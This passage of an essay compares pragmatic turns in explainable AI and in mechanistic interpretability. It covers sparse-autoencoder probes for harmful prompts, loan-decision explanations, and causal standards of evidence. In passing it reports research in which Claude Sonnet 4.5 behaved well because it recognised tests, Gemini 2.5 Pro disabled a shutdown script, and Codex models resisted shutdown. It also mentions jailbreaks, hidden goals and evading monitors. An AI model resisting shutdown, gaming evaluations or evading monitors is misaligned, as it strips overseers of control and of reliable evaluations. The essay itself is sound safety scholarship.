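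Afroogh and colleagues call the practical level "pragmatic", but they think users often don't need to understand a model at all, while Páez used the word for helping users understand it well enough for their purposes.

One of their arguments is that surrogate models are self-defeating. A surrogate that matched the original completely would make the original unnecessary, as Rudin had also argued. If it does not match completely, they say, users need another model to explain how the two relate, and so on without end. This second step is mistaken, because a developer can run both models on the same inputs and report, without a further model, that the surrogate's income rule holds for debts of up to 10.

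They also overstate some of the evidence against explanations. They cite an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians' accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased model with explanations. But accuracy fell by 11.3 points when the same model came without explanations, so the experiment does not show that the explanations caused the drop.

The division into two levels suits a hospital that is deciding whether to adopt a system. It leaves out people who need to know the reasons for one decision but are not doing science. A refused loan applicant usually has no equivalent of a family doctor, and a certificate for the lender's model would not show them what to contest. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge other risks of expert verification, including bias, delays and capture by powerful interests.

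### Correct for which purpose?

Pragmatists can reply that nobody can judge an explanation correct before deciding what it is for. Haufe and colleagues largely agree. They recommend first finding out what users need to know, and they expect this process to produce different standards of correctness for different uses. In the blood pressure example, four people could ask whether age matters and need different answers.

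| Who is asking | What they need to know | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A developer who wants to delete unused inputs | Does the output change if only the age entry changes? | Yes |
| A researcher looking for signs of the disease | Does age alone carry information about the disease? | No |
| A doctor looking for a treatment | Would a change in the age-related part of blood pressure change the disease? | No |
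| An auditor | Do outputs tend to be higher or lower for older patients? | No |

A Shapley value of −3 could help the developer but mislead the other three. The auditor, for example, could misjudge whether a model discriminates. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute, such as sex, to remove its influence from another input. An auditor who saw only the attribution might wrongly conclude that the model favoured one sex. Whether an employer may use the attribute this way is a legal question.

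The reply has a limit, because once someone has fixed the purpose, the answer is right or wrong however satisfied the user feels. Researchers can learn from interviews that a doctor is looking for a treatment, but not whether a method identifies one. Formal correctness is not enough either. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, more than half the participants predicted fewer than 80% of the AI's answers correctly, even with perfectly faithful heatmaps. Haufe and colleagues also accept that no proof can show that a formal problem captures what users meant, so they want developers to write the problem together with people from other professions.

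### A specification for a refused applicant

The two approaches fit together if developers take the question from the user, state it formally and then test both the method and its readers. Take the applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 12, both in thousands, who wants to know what to change before reapplying to the same lender. A *route* is a combination of income and debt that the lender would approve, where any smaller improvement in either figure would lead to a refusal. An explanation is correct if it meets these conditions:

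- The lender's model approves every route in the explanation.
- No listed change is larger than necessary.
- The explanation leaves out no route within an agreed range.
- The lender will apply the same rule until an agreed date.

Because there are only two inputs, a tester can check the first three conditions completely. If the range covers incomes from 35 to 60 and debts from 0 to 12, in whole thousands, there are 26 × 13 = 338 combinations to run. The stricter lender has one route, an income of 40 with a debt of 10. The lenient lender has two, an income of 40 with the present debt or a debt of 10 with the present income. The lender that sells debt advice and mentions only the debt fails the third condition.

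The specification also rules out some methods before anyone tests them on people. Shapley values by themselves fail it because they are the same for both lenders, even though the correct routes differ. Developers can try the remaining methods on invented lenders whose rules the tester knows.

The last step is to test readers. Volunteers read the notice and say whether the lender would approve the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 12, with an income of 35 and a debt of 10, and with both changes together. A comparison group reads a notice of the same length that gives no real reasons. An independent tester chooses the questions and sets the pass mark in advance, so the lender cannot leave out the question about income.

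The third condition becomes hard to check for larger models. Twenty inputs with ten possible values each give $10^{20}$ combinations. A tester could still run every listed route but might not find every missing one, so the notice should say that others may exist. The applicant would also have to judge which routes are realistic.

A lender that wanted to help applicants become less likely to default would need a different specification. An applicant could use an unrecorded loan from a relative to repay 2 of the 12, and would then meet the lender's debt limit while owing as much as before. To advise applicants on reducing their risk of default, the lender would have to know what causes people to default. Haufe and colleagues cite a result by Karimi and colleagues that guaranteeing such advice will work generally requires complete knowledge of the causal relationships, which past records alone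 cannot supply.

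## Has research on the insides of neural networks become pragmatic too?

Most of the methods described so far explain a model through its inputs and outputs. Mechanistic interpretability instead tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal computation by finding out what its parts represent and how they combine to produce an output. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team in this field gave up the goal of complete reverse-engineering and began to judge methods by how well they work on practical tasks. The team calls this approach pragmatic, but its intended users are researchers and developers, not doctors or loan applicants.

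### A practical test for sparse autoencoders

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites these activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each item, called a latent, stands for a concept people can recognise. A common version learns its dictionary by minimising

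$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1,$$

where $a$ is the list of activations, $\hat{a}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and $f$ lists how strongly each latent is active. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises the total strength of the latents, so that most of them stay at zero. Neither term measures whether the latents match the concepts that the model uses, and for a real language model nobody has a list of those concepts to check against.

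In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind therefore reported a test on a practical task, recognising prompts that ask for something harmful. They expected a classifier restricted to a few latents to be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data, and so to cope better with unfamiliar prompts. They compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the raw activations.

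Smith and colleagues trained both kinds of classifier on activations from Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, using 4,046 prompts. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some contained new jailbreaks, wordings meant to trick a model into helping with harmful requests. Others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

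The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where the score is the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A classifier with a single latent could not fit the training data. One with about 20 latents did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

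The autoencoders had also lost relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstructions instead of the original activations, its performance fell by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts but by 0.039 to 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The autoencoders helped the team find faults in the data. One latent that separated the two classes well seemed to respond to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected such differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the corrections too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could detect accidental patterns about as well. Two researchers worked on both projects, so the results are not fully independent.

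The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect autoencoder might have lost to the linear probe. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not a claim about autoencoders. The team replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, and that it had changed its mind because of several failed tasks and known defects, not this experiment alone.

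Smith and colleagues could not tell why the autoencoders performed worse. The autoencoders may have failed to capture the model's concept of harmful intent, or the model may have no such single concept. In the second case, the latents could describe the model correctly and still be a poor basis for a classifier that has to match human labels. Such a practical test therefore measures usefulness for one task and can't by itself show whether a description of a network is faithful.

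Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later tested the descriptions more directly in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They used artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. A real language model's activations may be structured differently, but the result makes it harder to blame the failures on badly chosen tasks.

### What DeepMind's team changed

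In December 2025, the team explained its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It still wants some researchers to pursue complete reverse-engineering, but only as one bet among several, partly because the errors in autoencoders' reconstructions show no sign of disappearing. Another reason is self-repair. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment does not reveal what the disabled part normally does.

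The team chooses problems by starting from a goal it calls a North Star, a step towards making artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work) turn out well. It then looks for a *proxy task*, one with a measurable result on today's models that indicates progress towards that goal. It tries the simplest methods first and develops new ones only if those fail. The team advises researchers who prefer to follow their curiosity to set a time limit, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms what they think they have found.

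*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk about his team's change of direction, uses Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but only because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with recognising tests. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

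The researchers did not need to understand much about the model to do this. But if the direction they subtracted also affects behaviour in other ways, the edit itself may have caused some of the misbehaviour, which would make the 8% hard to interpret. DeepMind's team doubts this happened but says researchers must check for it.

In another example, the team studied Gemini 2.5 Pro without looking inside it. The model was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that it would soon have to shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its decision, but the team used it only to form a hypothesis, which it tested by changing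 the prompt. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when given the same instruction.

The team regrets how it measured progress in 2024. It spent much of the year trying to reduce autoencoders' reconstruction error without using more latents, but could not say how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. Researchers in explainable AI have the same problem when they score explanations on formal properties without showing that these properties help anyone.

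A proxy task can also test understanding. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers who did not know the goal to discover it. The DeepMind team also accepts successful predictions as evidence of understanding, such as predicting that a small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. This is close to Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's standard of correct what-if inferences.

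### The case for complete reverse-engineering

Four days later Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal in a personal post, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A debugger shows the program's whole state, so it can reveal mistaken assumptions the programmer did not know they were making. Gao thinks a similar view of a network would help most when competing explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model might be scheming against its developers.

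He also argues that future AI will probably differ greatly from current models. People who fix software by switching settings until it works cannot tell when the fix will fail. If they understood why it worked, they could better judge which changes would break it.

Gao argues that ambitious research does have ways to measure progress. For example, researchers can test a *circuit*, a set of components they credit with a particular behaviour, by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains. He concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones.

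He also cites progress in finding simpler circuits. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao and his colleagues explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But Gao's team had trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 study examined an existing one. Gao expects the technique can be extended to existing models.

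One commenter replied that no one could ever hold all the detail of a large model in their head. They saw little reason to call the goal ambitious instead of pragmatic if it is only to answer particular questions more reliably. Another defended Gao, arguing that developers who optimise a model against a warning signal may teach it to evade that signal, and that deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

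The dispute continued in 2026 with *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post arguing that research on a network's internals takes extra effort but must compete on the same tasks with methods that ignore the internals. The field may then keep the work that scored well, even if it produced little understanding. This is a risk for a method that needs ten years of development. But without any practical test, researchers could spend those ten years on a method that never works, and DeepMind's experience with autoencoders shows that they can go a long time without noticing.

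### When will a result hold elsewhere?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers can expect a finding to generalise only if they have the right causal evidence for it. They distinguish three levels of evidence, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrate them with a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
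|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusals? | Researchers can predict refusals from these activations | Whether the activations cause refusals |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusals on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | Would a certain change have made the model refuse this particular prompt? | The change would have worked in this case | Whether it would work for other prompts |

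DeepMind's linear probe provides evidence at the first level. A company could use it to detect harmful prompts, but it does not show that Gemma uses the same pattern to decide what to answer.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the methods had established. For example, researchers might write that a component "encodes" a concept when their experiment had shown only that changing the component affects the output. The count depends on how Joshi and colleagues classified such verbs, and they do not suggest that the findings themselves are false.

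Even the right kind of experiment may produce results that fit several explanations. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, nobody can tell which of them a latent represents. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which explanations their evidence cannot distinguish, and what additional variation in the data would distinguish them.

They use the same reasoning against the view that interpretability can be wholly pragmatic. Success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 lies, and before each one the model writes "I should lie now". A detector that searches for this sentence would catch all 100, and so would one that recognises deception. Distinguishing the two detectors would require a test with lies that the model doesn't announce.

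DeepMind's team gives almost the same example of a bad lie detector and recommends testing on different kinds of data. The remaining disagreement is whether researchers need a causal theory to choose those tests. The linear probe had no theoretical guarantee, yet it scored 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, so a method can generalise without one. A sound theory would also give researchers a reason to expect the probe to work or fail on an untried jailbreak. Joshi and colleagues admit that guarantees at the counterfactual level are exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice.

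### Two different pragmatic turns

The pragmatic turns in explainable AI and in research on the insides of neural networks both grew out of dissatisfaction with standards that researchers had set for themselves. In both, researchers judge a method by how useful it is. The two turns differ in whom the method should be useful to and what it should improve.

| | Explainable AI | DeepMind's interpretability programme |
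|---|---|---|
| Users | Applicants, doctors, auditors and others, as well as developers | Researchers and developers |
| Who sets the purpose | The user's role, or whoever claims that a system is explainable | The research team, with the safety of future AI in mind |
| Sign of success | The audience can draw the inferences it needs | The method works on a measurable task |
| Is understanding necessary? | Yes | No |

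The last row shows the largest difference, because DeepMind's team includes work that uses a network's internals only to monitor or control it. Subtracting a direction from Claude's activations was useful even though it explained little. In this respect, the team's view is closer to Alex London's view of medical algorithms than to those of Páez or Nyrup and Robinson.

Success in one programme may therefore contribute nothing to the other. For example, a lender's developer could train a probe that detects an applicant's race from the activations of a credit-scoring network. The developer would then have a reason to investigate the network for discrimination, although the network might not use the information. A refused applicant would still not learn from the probe what to contest or change.

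The two literatures have little contact. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that academics had similar ideas earlier, but does not discuss Páez, Miller, or Nyrup and Robinson by name. It does thank Been Kim, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on evaluating interpretability with Finale Doshi-Velez, for influencing the team's thinking. Joshi and colleagues explicitly connect the two literatures by citing Nyrup and Robinson as a precursor of pragmatic interpretability, along with Doshi-Velez and Kim, Lipton, and Miller. Páez's 2019 paper and Nyrup and Robinson's 2022 definition predate DeepMind's programme, so they could not have addressed it.
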